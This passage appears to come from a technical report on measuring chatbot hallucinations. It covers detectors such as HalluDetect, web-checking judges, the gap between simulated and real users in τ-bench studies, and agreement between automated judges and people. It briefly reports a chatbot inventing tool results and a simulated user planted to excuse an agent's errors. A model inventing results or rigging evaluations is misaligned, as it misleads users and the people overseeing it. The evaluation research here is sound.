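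AA-Omniscience's "hallucination rate" is more unusual because it leaves out every question the model answered correctly. It divides the number of wrong answers by the total of wrong answers, partly wrong answers and abstentions. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right, gets 8 wrong and declines 2 has a rate of 80%. A model that gets 20 right, gets 20 wrong and declines 60 has a rate of 25%, although it gave more than twice as many wrong answers. GPT-5.5's rate of about 86% therefore means that it gave wrong answers to about 86% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, not that 86% of all its answers were wrong.

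### Small models that test for support

The judge in the blender example could be a large language model that follows written instructions. A much smaller program, called an *entailment model*, can also give the verdict, but without an explanation. It takes two texts and estimates whether the first supports the second. Researchers train it on pairs of texts labeled, for example, "supported" or "contradicted". Because it outputs only a score or a label, it is fast and cheap enough to check every reply.

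One such model is HHEM, from Vectara, a company that makes search and question-answering software. HHEM scores how well a source supports a piece of text. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Tamber, Bao and colleagues, describes how Vectara has used it since 2023 to rank language models by how often they hallucinate when given a source. LettuceDetect, another small model, marks the words in an answer that it finds unsupported.

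These models need only a source and an answer, but an engineer can't tell them which kinds of statement matter, so they can flag ordinary conversation as hallucination. *HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) describes a legal chatbot helping someone who wanted a tattoo parlour to cover medical expenses. The chatbot offered to draft a complaint and asked whether the customer had any evidence. LettuceDetect flagged polite phrases and the question as hallucinations because no legal document supported them.

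In a test on 115 conversations with this chatbot, LettuceDetect had a recall of 97% and HHEM 98%, but their precision was only 31% and 28%. The test was difficult for these models because their developers had designed them for single questions and answers. An engineer could probably reduce the false alarms by extracting the claims first, so that the small model receives no greetings or questions.

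Tamber and colleagues also found existing detectors too limited, so they used a large language model to build a new judge called FaithJudge. They give it hallucinations that people have already labelled as examples of what to look for.

### HalluDetect and the five legal chatbots

Anaokar and colleagues built HalluDetect, a hallucination detector, for a chatbot that helps people in India with complaints against companies. The chatbot searches a collection of legal documents on more than 20 sectors, including banking and telecoms. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, then writes a reply from the four passages that best match the question.

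HalluDetect examines one reply at a time. It first repeats the search but retrieves twice as many passages, so that it is less likely to flag a true statement for lack of evidence. A language model also summarizes the earlier conversation. The detector then works in three stages:

1. **Analysis.** A language model compares the reply with the passages and the summary, and lists suspicious sentences with a reason for each.
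2. **Filtering.** A second prompt gives each suspicious sentence a severity from 1 to 5, and the detector drops everything below 4.
3. **Aggregation.** The detector collects the remaining sentences from the whole conversation, with the reasons and the turns in which they occurred.

In one conversation, a user asked whether there were consumer courts in Tripura, a state in north-eastern India. The chatbot said the state commission was in Agartala, gave two phone numbers and offered further help. The analysis flagged all three because none appeared in the retrieved passages. The filter gave the location a 4, the phone numbers a 5 and the offer of help a 1, so it removed only the offer.

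The severity score estimates how much harm a sentence could do if it were false, not whether it is false. Agartala is the capital of Tripura, so the commission may well be there. HalluDetect flagged an unfaithful statement, but an unfaithful statement can still be factually correct. The filter can also remove real hallucinations if their consequences seem minor, so the resulting rate counts only those the detector scores as serious.

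Under the instructions for the analysis stage, the model should also ignore omissions and any remedy that the documents don't mention, as long as the remedy is plausible and doesn't contradict them. Ignoring such remedies prevents many false alarms about sensible advice, but it would also let through a reasonable-sounding legal remedy that the chatbot had invented.

In the 115 test conversations, legal experts asked the simplest version of the chatbot about detailed points of consumer law. With OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as its language model, HalluDetect reached 94% recall and 54% precision. With Llama 3.1, it had about the same precision but only 81% recall. HalluDetect raised far fewer false alarms than the two small models, but nearly half of its flags were wrong. In one case it flagged an email address as invented, although the user had supplied it earlier in the chat. It also failed to flag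 a false address for Air India's Bangalore office that appeared nowhere in the documents.

The recall figure may be too high. Anaokar and colleagues give two accounts of how people labelled the conversations. In one, reviewers went through HalluDetect's output, marked each flag as correct or wrong, and added any hallucinations it had missed. In the other, legal experts had marked the hallucinations themselves, and language researchers compared each detector's output with those marks. Under the first method, reviewers may overlook the same hallucinations the detector did. If a set of conversations contains 100 hallucinations and the detector finds 80, its true recall is 80%. But if the reviewers notice only 5 of the 20 it missed, they will calculate a recall of 80 out of 85, or 94%.

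The detector also uses more computation than the chatbot. It processed about 69,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per conversation, compared with 27,500 for the chatbot, and called the language model 23 times instead of 11. The researchers estimated that checking one conversation would take 23 minutes at 50 tokens a second. A shop can run many checks in parallel overnight, but a check like this is too slow to run before sending each reply.

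Anaokar and colleagues then used HalluDetect to compare five designs of the chatbot. A program called ChatSimulator played the customers. It took 30 of the experts' conversations, summarized each one, and told a language model to act as someone in the same situation. Each design then talked to these simulated customers:

- **Vanilla** searches the documents and writes a reply.
- **Prompt-engineered** has extra instructions, such as to give contact details only if the documents contain them.
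- **EditorBot** uses another call to the language model to remove unsupported statements from the reply.
- **FactChecker** extracts the factual claims from the reply, checks them and corrects the false ones.
- **AgentBot** has a "receptionist" that passes each message to a "paralegal", a "lawyer" or a "drafter", each with its own instructions.

| Design | Flagged hallucinations per turn | Tokens not flagged | Conversations with a flag |
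|---|---|---|---|
| **Vanilla** | 0.82 | 93.8% | 18 of 30 |
| **Prompt-engineered** | 0.77 | 94.0% | 19 of 30 |
| **EditorBot** | 0.45 | 95.6% | 17 of 30 |
| **FactChecker** | 0.59 | 95.9% | 15 of 30 |
| **AgentBot** | 0.42 | 96.1% | 14 of 30 |

AgentBot does best on every measure, but the order of the others depends on the denominator. EditorBot does better than FactChecker on hallucinations per turn but worse on the other two measures. The prompt-engineered design looks slightly better than Vanilla per turn, but one more of its conversations contained a flag. Averaging each conversation's per-turn rate also puts Vanilla ahead, at 0.79 against 0.89. With 30 conversations per design, gaps of one or two conversations could easily be due to chance.

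FactChecker may trail EditorBot per turn partly because of its instructions. It labels each claim true, false or unverifiable, but corrects only the false ones. A phone number that appears in none of the documents is unverifiable, so it can survive the check, and HalluDetect would then flag it. EditorBot has instructions to delete such details. Its prompt also describes hallucinations in almost the same words as HalluDetect's, which gave it an advantage because HalluDetect scored the test.

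Any ranking of this kind also assumes that the detector makes the same mistakes with every design. If a chatbot makes *h* hallucinations per turn, and the detector has recall *R* and raises *f* false flags per turn, the measured number is

flags per turn = R × h + f

Suppose two designs both make 0.3 hallucinations per turn, and a detector catches 90% of them. If the detector also raises 0.2 false flags per turn for one design and 0.4 for the other, it will report 0.47 and 0.67 hallucinations per turn, and the second design will look much worse even though both hallucinate at the same rate.

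That could matter here because all 115 labelled conversations came from Vanilla, so nobody measured the detector's errors on the other four designs. If 46% of its flags were also false in the simulated conversations, about 0.37 of Vanilla's 0.82 flags per turn were false, almost as large as AgentBot's lead of 0.40. AgentBot's paralegal also has instructions to ask questions and give no advice, so some of its turns may contain little for a detector to flag. AgentBot may be the most accurate design, but people would have to label a sample of conversations from each design to establish that.

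### Searching the web

The judge can search the web to check claims about the wider world that the shop's documents don't cover, such as whether Dutch sockets supply 110 or 230 volts. SAFE, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2024, splits an answer into claims, rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, and discards those irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, a language model sends several queries to Google, reads the results and decides whether they support the claim. SAFE's verdicts didn't always match those of human raters.

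SAFE reads search snippets, the short extracts that a search engine shows under each result. A snippet is often enough to check a voltage or a date of birth, but rarely enough to check what a court decided on a particular point or what a medical guideline recommends for one group of patients, because that detail is usually deep in the full document.

HalluHard's judge therefore opens the sources. In its example, a chatbot states that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions for testing language models, covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cites the paper that introduced it. The paper exists, and a snippet would confirm that it is about factual questions. But the full text shows that the claim is wrong, because SimpleQA's questions must have answers that don't change over time.

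Fan and colleagues wrote 250 starting questions each on legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. The simulated user adds two follow-ups, so each conversation has three questions and three answers. To limit the cost, the researchers used 100 starting questions in each subject except programming and checked up to five claims per answer, which gives at most 1,500 claims per model in each of those three subjects.

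A claim consists of a statement and the source that the model cited for it. The judge searches the web for the source, downloads the full text, including PDF files, and gives two separate verdicts:

- **Does the reference exist as cited?** Every detail must match. If a model cites a real court case with the wrong year, the answer is no, even if it is obvious which case it meant.
- **Does the source support the statement?** The source must support all of it. If a statement has two parts and the source confirms only one, the answer is no.

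A claim is a hallucination if it fails either test, unless the model has admitted that it can't verify the claim. The judge also doesn't record a hallucination when a technical fault or a blocked site prevents it from opening a page, so it may miss some false claims whose sources are hard to reach.

Separate verdicts on a claim's reference and its content show effects of web search that a single verdict would hide. On research questions without web search, about 39% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims had a faulty reference and 84% lacked support from the source, with some claims in both groups. With web search, these figures fell to 7% and 30%. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, faulty references fell from 28% to 6%, but unsupported claims fell only from 74% to 52%. Search nearly eliminated invented papers but was less effective at making the models describe real papers correctly, partly because they couldn't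 open PDF files from the links they found.

| Hallucination rate (%) | Legal cases | Research questions | Medical guidelines | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.5, with web search** | 33 | 30 | 29 | 29 | 30 |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 45 | 84 | 86 | 26 | 60 |
| **GPT-5.2 Thinking, with web search** | 36 | 53 | 49 | 16 | 38 |
| **GPT-5.2 Thinking** | 34 | 75 | 74 | 32 | 54 |
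| **GPT-5 nano** | 77 | 97 | 95 | 71 | 85 |

The average in the last column combines a rate per claim for the first three subjects with a rate per answer for programming, where an answer counts if it contains at least one invented installation step, import or function call. The researchers judged programming answers whole because a chatbot may call a function that it defined earlier in the same answer. A judge that searched the web for that function alone would find nothing and wrongly call it invented.

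These models date from 2025, and the rise in the best AA-Omniscience score suggests that newer ones would do better. But AA-Omniscience doesn't check citations, so it can't show by how much.

HalluHard includes a case in which longer answers contained more hallucinated claims despite a slightly lower hallucination rate. When Claude Opus 4.5 answered legal questions with little reasoning, the researchers extracted 1,184 claims, of which 46.2% (about 547) were hallucinations. With the most reasoning, it produced 1,454 claims, of which 44.8% (about 651) were hallucinations.

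Hallucinations increased over a conversation only in the three subjects with citations. Models later repeated between 3% and 20% of the wrong references from their first answer to a research question. In programming, hallucinations became less frequent. Those conversations tended to start with a request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function, which gave the models fewer chances to make things up.

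In a separate experiment with short questions, Fan and colleagues asked models about obscure but real artworks and papers, and about ones that didn't exist. The models were more likely to reply that they didn't know the invented items, and made more mistakes about the real ones, perhaps because the training data contained just enough about them to produce a guess. A shop writing scenarios to provoke hallucinations could therefore start with a little-known accessory it really sells before trying a product the engineer made up.

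To check the judge, two people examined about 120 claims, which took roughly ten hours. The judge agreed with the human verdicts on whether the source supported a claim 87.9% of the time, and the two people agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. With so few claims, the judge's figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so this check can't establish that the judge agrees with people less often than a second person would. It also can't show whether the judge's errors make the measured hallucination rates too high or too low, because the agreement figure doesn't separate missed hallucinations from false alarms.

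The researchers wanted an automated judge because checking claims by hand takes so long. At five minutes a claim, a person would need about 375 hours to check the 4,500 claims from one model in the three subjects with citations.

The shop would do better to check only general facts on the web, and to check policy claims against its documents and claims about an order against the tool records. A web search won't find a customer's delivery date or a rule in the shop's internal manual. For a question about the shop's refund period, it might return an old copy of the policy from another site.

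### One verdict on the whole conversation

Some faults, such as asking Mark to confirm the name he has just given, don't appear in any single claim. To catch them, the judge can read the whole conversation and apply a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. The shop's rubric might ask:

- Did the chatbot check the order number before it granted a refund?
- Did any reply contradict an earlier one?
- Did the chatbot leave out a condition that the customer needed to know?
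- When the documents had no answer, did the chatbot admit it?

The first question is about procedure, so the judge needs the tool records to answer it. The third would reveal the missing rule about the original box, which checking individual claims would not. To answer it, the judge also needs the shop's documents. Without them, it has to rely on what sounds plausible and could accept the claim about a free courier.

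A judge using a rubric can find only the faults that the rubric's author thought of. If the criteria are vague, judges may also disagree. When the criterion is "accurate and helpful", one judge may fail a conversation for a wrong postage price while another passes it because the customer got the refund. A judge may also overlook one wrong number in a long transcript. If the judge has to quote the sentence behind each failure, as in HalluDetect, an engineer can check the verdict without rereading the whole conversation.

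A shop can check the claims in every reply and then apply the rubric once at the end of the conversation. It should report the two results separately, because the claim check produces a share of claims and the rubric produces a share of conversations.

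## Do simulated users behave like real ones, and does it change the result?

The direct test is to replace the simulated user with a person and keep the scenario, the chatbot and the scoring the same. Two studies from 2026 did this with τ-bench's shop and airline tasks. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in all 165 tasks, with three people per task, and then had 31 language models play the same customers. Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 of the shop tasks and recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, who did four tasks each. Both studies measured whether the chatbot completed the task, but neither checked whether everything it wrote was true.

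### What simulated customers do differently

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". The agent failed to find the account and asked again, and the participant later wasn't sure which order it was. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

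In an airline task, the agent had the wrong booking. The human participant wrote "Wrong reservation" and repeated it. GPT-4o, as the simulated user, apologized and asked the agent to add three bags to the wrong booking anyway.

About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of the messages GPT-4o wrote as a simulated user. GPT-4o used polite phrases in 49% of its messages, while people used them in 15% of theirs. It also expressed doubt twice as often as people did, even when its instructions were clear.

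In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) found similar differences outside customer service. They collected 1,000 real conversations with chatbots on 16 subjects, including travel, job applications and mental health. They summarized what each person wanted and had simulated users pursue the same aim in conversations with GPT-4o-mini. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. As a simulated user, GPT-4o-mini wrote 418 when told only to act as a human user, and GPT-5.2 wrote 2,102 when given a detailed persona. The simulated users also tended to praise the assistant more and reveal more about themselves. They lacked what the researchers call "friction", the gaps and misunderstandings that real users bring to a conversation. The researchers infer that tests with simulated users may be too optimistic, but they didn't measure how well the assistant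 performed.

The evidence on how simulated customers react to mistakes is more limited. Zhou, Sun and colleagues searched all of a customer's messages, not only those that followed an error, for phrases that suggest a change of course, such as "on second thought". They found such phrases in 19% of GPT-4o's messages, compared with 8% of people's. But in a smaller comparison on 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini changed course less often than people did.

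### The User-Sim Index

Zhou, Sun and colleagues combine these differences into a User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100. Four of its six parts compare behaviour. If a simulated user does something at rate *M* and people do it at rate *H*, the score for that behaviour is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

A behavior scores 100 if simulated users and people show it at the same rate. Very short messages make up 1% of GPT-4o's messages and 29% of people's, which scores about 7. GPT-4o's use of polite phrases scores about 48. Each part averages several such scores.

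The fifth part compares results. The researchers sort the tasks into difficulty levels and find the gap at each level between the agent's success rate with people and with the simulated user. The average gap, weighted by the number of tasks at each level, is the *calibration error*:

calibration error = Σ w<sub>i</sub> |success with people<sub>i</sub> − success with simulated users<sub>i</sub>|

The sixth part compares the ratings that people and models gave the agent in a survey after each conversation. The index is the unweighted average of the six parts.

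| | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Style (length, politeness, punctuation)** | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 30.8 |
| **How much information, and when** | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 50.8 |
| **Doubts and questions** | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 56.8 |
| **Reactions to errors** | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 80.0 |
| **Agent's success rate (100 minus calibration error)** | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
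| **Ratings of the agent** | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 67.4 |
| **User-Sim Index** | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 62.0 |

The column for people compares groups of participants with one another, so it shows the score a realistic simulated user could reach. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest of the 31 models, at 76.0. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, well below the small GPT-4o-mini at 72.1.

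DeepSeek-V3.1 loses most of its points on style and ratings. A shop that uses a separate judge doesn't need the simulated customer's rating of the chatbot, and it may not care much about punctuation. The second and third rows matter more because they affect what the chatbot has to infer.

A simulated user that writes more like a customer also doesn't necessarily give a more accurate success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3 on the index, but its calibration error was 8.1 percentage points, the same as the error between groups of people. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5 and had an error of 17.2 points.

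### Does the agent look better than it is?

In Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study, the agent (GPT-5.2) completed 63.6% of the tasks with human users. It completed more with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users, up to 77.8%. It completed fewer with the four models trained to imitate people, which the researchers attribute to those models' trouble following the task instructions, not to greater realism.

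Changing the simulated user can affect the score as much as updating the chatbot. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 shop tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 playing the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer model may have seen the tasks during training, which would make it an unusually well-informed customer. A shop that upgrades its simulated user and its chatbot at the same time can't tell which upgrade changed the score.

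For the comparison with people, Seshadri and colleagues ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They picked three tasks at each of the six possible success levels, from no successes to five. The calibration error for participants in the United States was 15.1 points, with the agent doing better with people than in simulation on some tasks and worse on others. It succeeded 30.8% of the time with people on tasks where it had failed every simulated run. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five simulated runs, or 60%, its success rate with people was 39.0%.

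Zhou, Sun and colleagues describe simulated users as an "easy mode" for the agent. Seshadri and colleagues, in a smaller study, also found that simulated users make the agent look better overall, though worse on the hardest tasks. They chose equal numbers of tasks with success rates of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% with simulated customers, so the average had to be 50%. With Americans it was 45.2%, about five points lower. The calibration error is three times as large as that difference because it ignores the direction of each gap, so overestimates and underestimates add up instead of cancelling.

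The underestimate on the hardest tasks is probably due in part to how the researchers chose them. They picked tasks that the agent failed in all five runs with simulated customers, then used those same runs as the score for simulated customers. That score was 0%, so any success with people makes it an underestimate. Some of these tasks may have been included by bad luck, since an agent that can complete a task 30% of the time will still fail five times in a row about 17% of the time. A fresh set of runs with the same simulated customer would therefore probably have scored above zero. When the researchers told the simulated customer to be less polite and ran the tasks again, 11 of the 18 moved to a different level. The new instruction may have moved some of them, but with five runs per task, chance would have moved some as well.

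Luck is a poor explanation for the overestimate on the moderate tasks. Their 60% score with this simulated customer was below its 68% average over all 115 shop tasks, so repeating them should, if anything, have raised the score slightly rather than lowered it towards 39%. But this result depends on only three tasks.

The studies also differed in ways that could affect the size of the bias. Seshadri and colleagues gave people and simulated customers the same opening line, which included the customer's email address. This removed one advantage of simulated customers, who otherwise tend to identify themselves more fully than people do. Zhou, Sun and colleagues used a language model to discard conversations in which participants hadn't played their part properly. This probably raised the success rate with people, so the true inflation may be larger than they measured.

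There is also reason to suspect the opposite. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with human customers and 45 with simulated ones. They blamed the customer alone for 62% of the failures with humans and 40% of those with simulated customers. Some of the human mistakes are realistic, but others may have happened because the participants were following an instruction sheet. People returning something they own are less likely to forget which item it is.

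### Whose behaviour does a simulated customer match?

Seshadri and colleagues also compared White American participants who mostly spoke Standard American English with Black American participants who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with the first group and 39.4% with the second. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among participants aged 55 or over, the gap was 19 percentage points, although only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English.

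The simulated customers' average of 50% was therefore almost exactly right for one group and about 11 points too high for the other. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. With the second group, the agent more often took the right action with the wrong details, such as exchanging an item for the wrong model. A shop that tested only with simulated customers would see an acceptable average and would not learn that the chatbot served some customers much worse.

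Success rates differed less between countries. Among people aged 18 to 34, they were 46.2% in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria, and the researchers found no statistically significant differences.

### Making simulated users more realistic

Telling a simulated user to behave more like a person can make one habit more realistic and another less so. Zhou, Sun and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But its share of doubtful messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and it became no more emotional. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

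Seshadri and colleagues had mixed results as well. Limiting polite phrases reduced the calibration error for speakers of African American Vernacular English by 4.9 points but increased it for speakers of Standard American English by 2.4 points. Giving the simulated customer an Indian name and city brought its results closer to those of Indian participants, but using a Kenyan name and city moved its results further from those of Kenyan participants.

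*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) replaces this guesswork with an automated search. A program writes personas, has simulated users adopt them, and compares the resulting conversations with real ones, including the 495 that Zhou, Sun and colleagues collected. A language model then revises the program, and the cycle repeats. Human readers took the resulting users for people 80.4% of the time, nearly twice as often as the standard ones. Training agents on conversations with these users also improved task completion for live users by 23%. This suggests that the simulated users were difficult in some of the ways real users are, though the improvement was again in task success, not hallucination.

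The other remedy is to train a model on real conversations. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 88,000 technical support chats between customers and human staff at Orange, a French telecoms company. The models were small by current standards, with at most a billion parameters. Sixteen volunteers from the company then read pairs of conversations, without knowing which were real, and chose the more realistic one in each pair.

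| | Realism, according to people (Elo rating) | Customer's coherence, according to the judge (0–5) |
|---|---|---|
| **Real conversations** | 1111 | 4.52 |
| **Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained on real chats** | 1103 | 4.82 |
| **GPT-4o-mini, instructed only** | 845 | 4.98 |

An Elo rating summarizes the results of such comparisons. The difference in ratings between the trained model and GPT-4o-mini means that readers would prefer the trained model about four times in five. Readers could hardly tell the trained model from real customers. There were only 333 votes, but the gap to GPT-4o-mini was large enough to appear in all 1,000 of the researchers' random resamplings of the votes.

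The judge was also GPT-4o-mini, so it may have favoured its own writing. Oddly, it also rated real customers as less coherent than all but two of the simulated ones. Real people ignore questions and change the subject, and a judge that rewards coherence will penalize a simulated user for doing the same. *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in 795 real conversations and found that the scores, and sometimes the ranking of similar models, changed with the choice of judge.

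The volunteers may also have missed differences between the real and simulated conversations. Veyret and colleagues trained a small program to tell the two apart, and it was right 97.7% of the time when the simulated conversations came from the best trained model. The program may have relied on differences that matter, such as a shortage of unusual problems, or on trivial ones. The models also played both the customer and the support agent, so some of the differences may have come from the agent's side.

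A model trained to imitate one kind of user may not imitate another well. In Liu, Yun and colleagues' comparison, UserLM-8b matched real users' feedback and choice of requests much better than GPT-4o-mini did. That result may overstate its ability, because part of the comparison set came from WildChat, which its developers used to train it. When it played a customer in τ-bench, it scored only 62.0 on the User-Sim Index and sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. A shop that wants to train a simulated customer would probably do better with its own transcripts, as Orange did.

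### Can a test tell a good simulated user from a bad one?

Human readers, a judge and a trained program can all disagree about realism, so the measures themselves need checking. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) checks them by planting faults. A simulated user replayed real sessions in which people had worked with agents on things such as web apps, games and designs. It replayed each session twice, once normally and once with a deliberate fault. The ten kinds of fault included pursuing a different goal, dropping requirements, stopping early, switching language and approving broken work. A good measure should give the faulty version a lower score.

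The researchers tried four existing sets of measures and counted a fault as caught if any measure in the set reliably detected it. SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each caught six of the ten faults, VISTA caught five, and the behavioural part of the User-Sim Index caught none. The User-Sim Index's result counts less against it because it was made to compare simulated users' short customer-service conversations with people's, and it cannot check whether an individual simulated user stuck to its own goal.

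All four failed to detect a simulated user that had been told to favour one agent by excusing its errors and praising its work. This fault matters most when choosing between two chatbots, because it can reverse the result while every conversation looks natural. When the simulated user approved broken work, VISTA's measures almost always gave a set of 100 faulty conversations a higher average score than a set of 100 sound ones, though this tendency was much weaker for single conversations.

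Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' own set of measures caught all ten faults, but they designed it with those faults in mind. It also works better for comparing averages than for sorting individual conversations. For five of the faults, a cut-off strict enough to reject 95% of the faulty conversations would also have rejected 90% of the sound ones.

They then compared six simulated users on 351 real sessions to see whether each ranked nine agents in the same order as real users' reactions did. The best simulated user, from SimulatorArena, put about 6 of the 36 pairs of agents in the wrong order. One based on Claude Sonnet 5, which was better at reproducing real users' behaviour and goals, got about 10 wrong. As with the User-Sim Index, the most realistic simulated user didn't give the most accurate result.

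In one example, a simulated user asked for a logo and a banner. One agent delivered two image files, while another delivered only text prompts for making them elsewhere. The simulated user called both "perfect". If the shop's judge checks every claim against the documents, misplaced praise won't directly change its verdicts. But a customer who is satisfied too soon will stop asking questions, which gives the chatbot fewer chances to make something up.

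### Do these differences affect hallucinations?

None of the studies comparing simulated users with people counted hallucinations, so any effect on the hallucination rate has to be inferred. Other experiments show that a user's behaviour can change how often a chatbot is wrong, so it is reasonable to infer that simulated users would affect the rate, but it is unclear whether they would raise or lower it.

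*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tests what happens when a question leaves out the thing it refers to, as when a customer asks "can I still return it?" without saying what "it" is. Five open-weight models asked for clarification in only about a third of such cases. In the rest they guessed, and their answers were right less often than with complete questions but sounded just as confident. Tests in which simulated customers always name the product would not reveal this problem.

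**False beliefs.** In *Phare* (2025), users put false or disputed claims to 17 models in tones ranging from unsure to very confident. A confident tone made 10 of the models significantly worse at correcting the claim, and reduced their accuracy by up to 15%. This suggests writing two versions of the shop's free-courier scenario, one where the customer asks whether there is a courier and one where she asks when the courier is coming.

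**Pressure and typing errors.** A model that gets a pushy or badly typed question wrong might not have known the answer however the question was worded. *HACK* (2025) deals with this by first finding questions that a model can answer, then adding persuasive wording and typing errors. The shop could do the same by asking its chatbot a plain question about postage before testing it with the impatient customer.

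In Shim and colleagues' experiment, one model invented tool results more often when users asked for unavailable services. This is the most direct evidence from simulated customer service that users' behaviour changes the result.

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) reports that eight models lost 36 points of accuracy on average when users gave a task in pieces instead of all at once. A further exchange that clarified something without changing the task lowered accuracy by another four points. The newest models did much better in programming, where GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 stayed at 85% or above. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) describes a similar loss on medical questions, where models did worse when a conversation led them through a series of two-way choices than when they faced a single one. Both papers measured correct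 answers, and a model that gets a task wrong hasn't necessarily stated a falsehood. However, Fan and colleagues found more hallucinations in later turns when models had to cite sources.

Together, these results suggest that a clear, patient customer who explains everything at the start will make a chatbot look more truthful than it is. But simulated customers have other habits that could have the opposite effect. They write more than people do, and Seshadri and colleagues found that they asked questions in 19% of their messages, compared with 10% for people. Every extra question gives the chatbot another chance to be wrong. In the same study, the agent left out or misstated required information in 31% of tasks with simulated customers and in 12% to 24% with the various groups of people. This is the closest either τ-bench study comes to measuring false statements, and it suggests that chatbots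 make more errors with simulated customers. However, the measure combines omissions with misstatements, and only misstatements could be hallucinations.

A shop can measure the difference between simulated and real users for its own chatbot. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend testing widely with simulated users, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every area the chatbot covers. To study hallucinations, the shop would check the chatbot's statements the same way in both sets of conversations.

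The smaller set must still be large enough to detect a difference. Suppose 14 of 100 conversations with simulated customers contain a hallucination, compared with 22 of 100 with people. The difference is eight percentage points, but its margin of error is about 11, so it could easily be due to chance. With 400 conversations of each kind and the same rates, the margin would fall to about five points, and the shop could conclude that its simulated customers trigger fewer hallucinations than people do.

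## How often does an automated verdict match a human one?

In studies from 2025 and 2026, automated judges agreed with human reviewers on about 80% to 100% of cases. Agreement was highest for short answers that the judge could compare with an answer key. A shop can't assume the same level of agreement for its own chatbot, because the questions given to judges and the methods for choosing test cases varied between studies.

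### Short answers with an answer key

An automated judge's task is easiest when it requires no knowledge of the facts. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models about things that don't exist, such as the chief executive of a made-up company called Dalete Systems. Any name was a hallucination, so the judge only had to tell an answer from a refusal. Its verdicts matched a manual check on all 200 randomly selected responses.

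TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, is slightly harder to mark because the judge has to compare each answer with a list of acceptable ones. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 mini to mark a small model's answers. Five doctoral students independently marked 100 of them, and their majority verdict matched the judge's on 99. The exception was an irrelevant answer containing the words "I don't know", which the judge recorded as a refusal and the students recorded as wrong.

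The sample had only 100 answers, so the true agreement rate could be as low as 95%. Hu and colleagues also compared GPT-5 mini with judges from Anthropic and Google on up to 200 answers, and all three gave the same verdict 97.7% of the time. This figure covers only the answers that all three marked, and Google's model skipped nearly 30%.

Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, tested GPT-5 mini on many more answers. They used TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to elicit common misconceptions and whose answers people have already labelled correct or incorrect.

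| | People: incorrect | People: correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: incorrect** | 869 | 83 | 952 |
| **Judge: correct** | 4 | 897 | 901 |
| **Total** | 873 | 980 | 1,853 |

The judge and the people agree on 1,766 of the 1,853 answers, or 95.3%. To calculate Cohen's kappa, we need the agreement that chance alone would produce. The judge marked 51.4% of the answers incorrect and people marked 47.1% incorrect, so two raters who gave random verdicts at those rates would agree on

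0.514 × 0.471 + 0.486 × 0.529 = 0.499

of the answers. Kappa is then

(0.953 − 0.499) / (1 − 0.499) = 0.91

The judge rejected 83 of the 980 correct answers (8.5%), typically because they were hedged or incomplete, but accepted only 4 of the 873 incorrect ones (0.5%). It therefore makes a model look less accurate than it is, and might penalize a chatbot for being cautious.

The kappa of 0.91 also depends on nearly half the answers being wrong. If only 2% were wrong and the judge still made each kind of mistake as often as it does now, it would agree with people on 92% of answers, but kappa would fall to about 0.30.

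Fujikawa and Sato also had the judge do a second check that a simpler test wouldn't include. They started with 2,000 answers, had the judge recheck every answer it had marked incorrect, this time using its own knowledge, and discarded the 147 that it then accepted. Without this recheck, the judge would have agreed with people on only 88.3% of the 2,000 answers if people had labelled all 147 correct, and on 95.7% if they had labelled all 147 incorrect.

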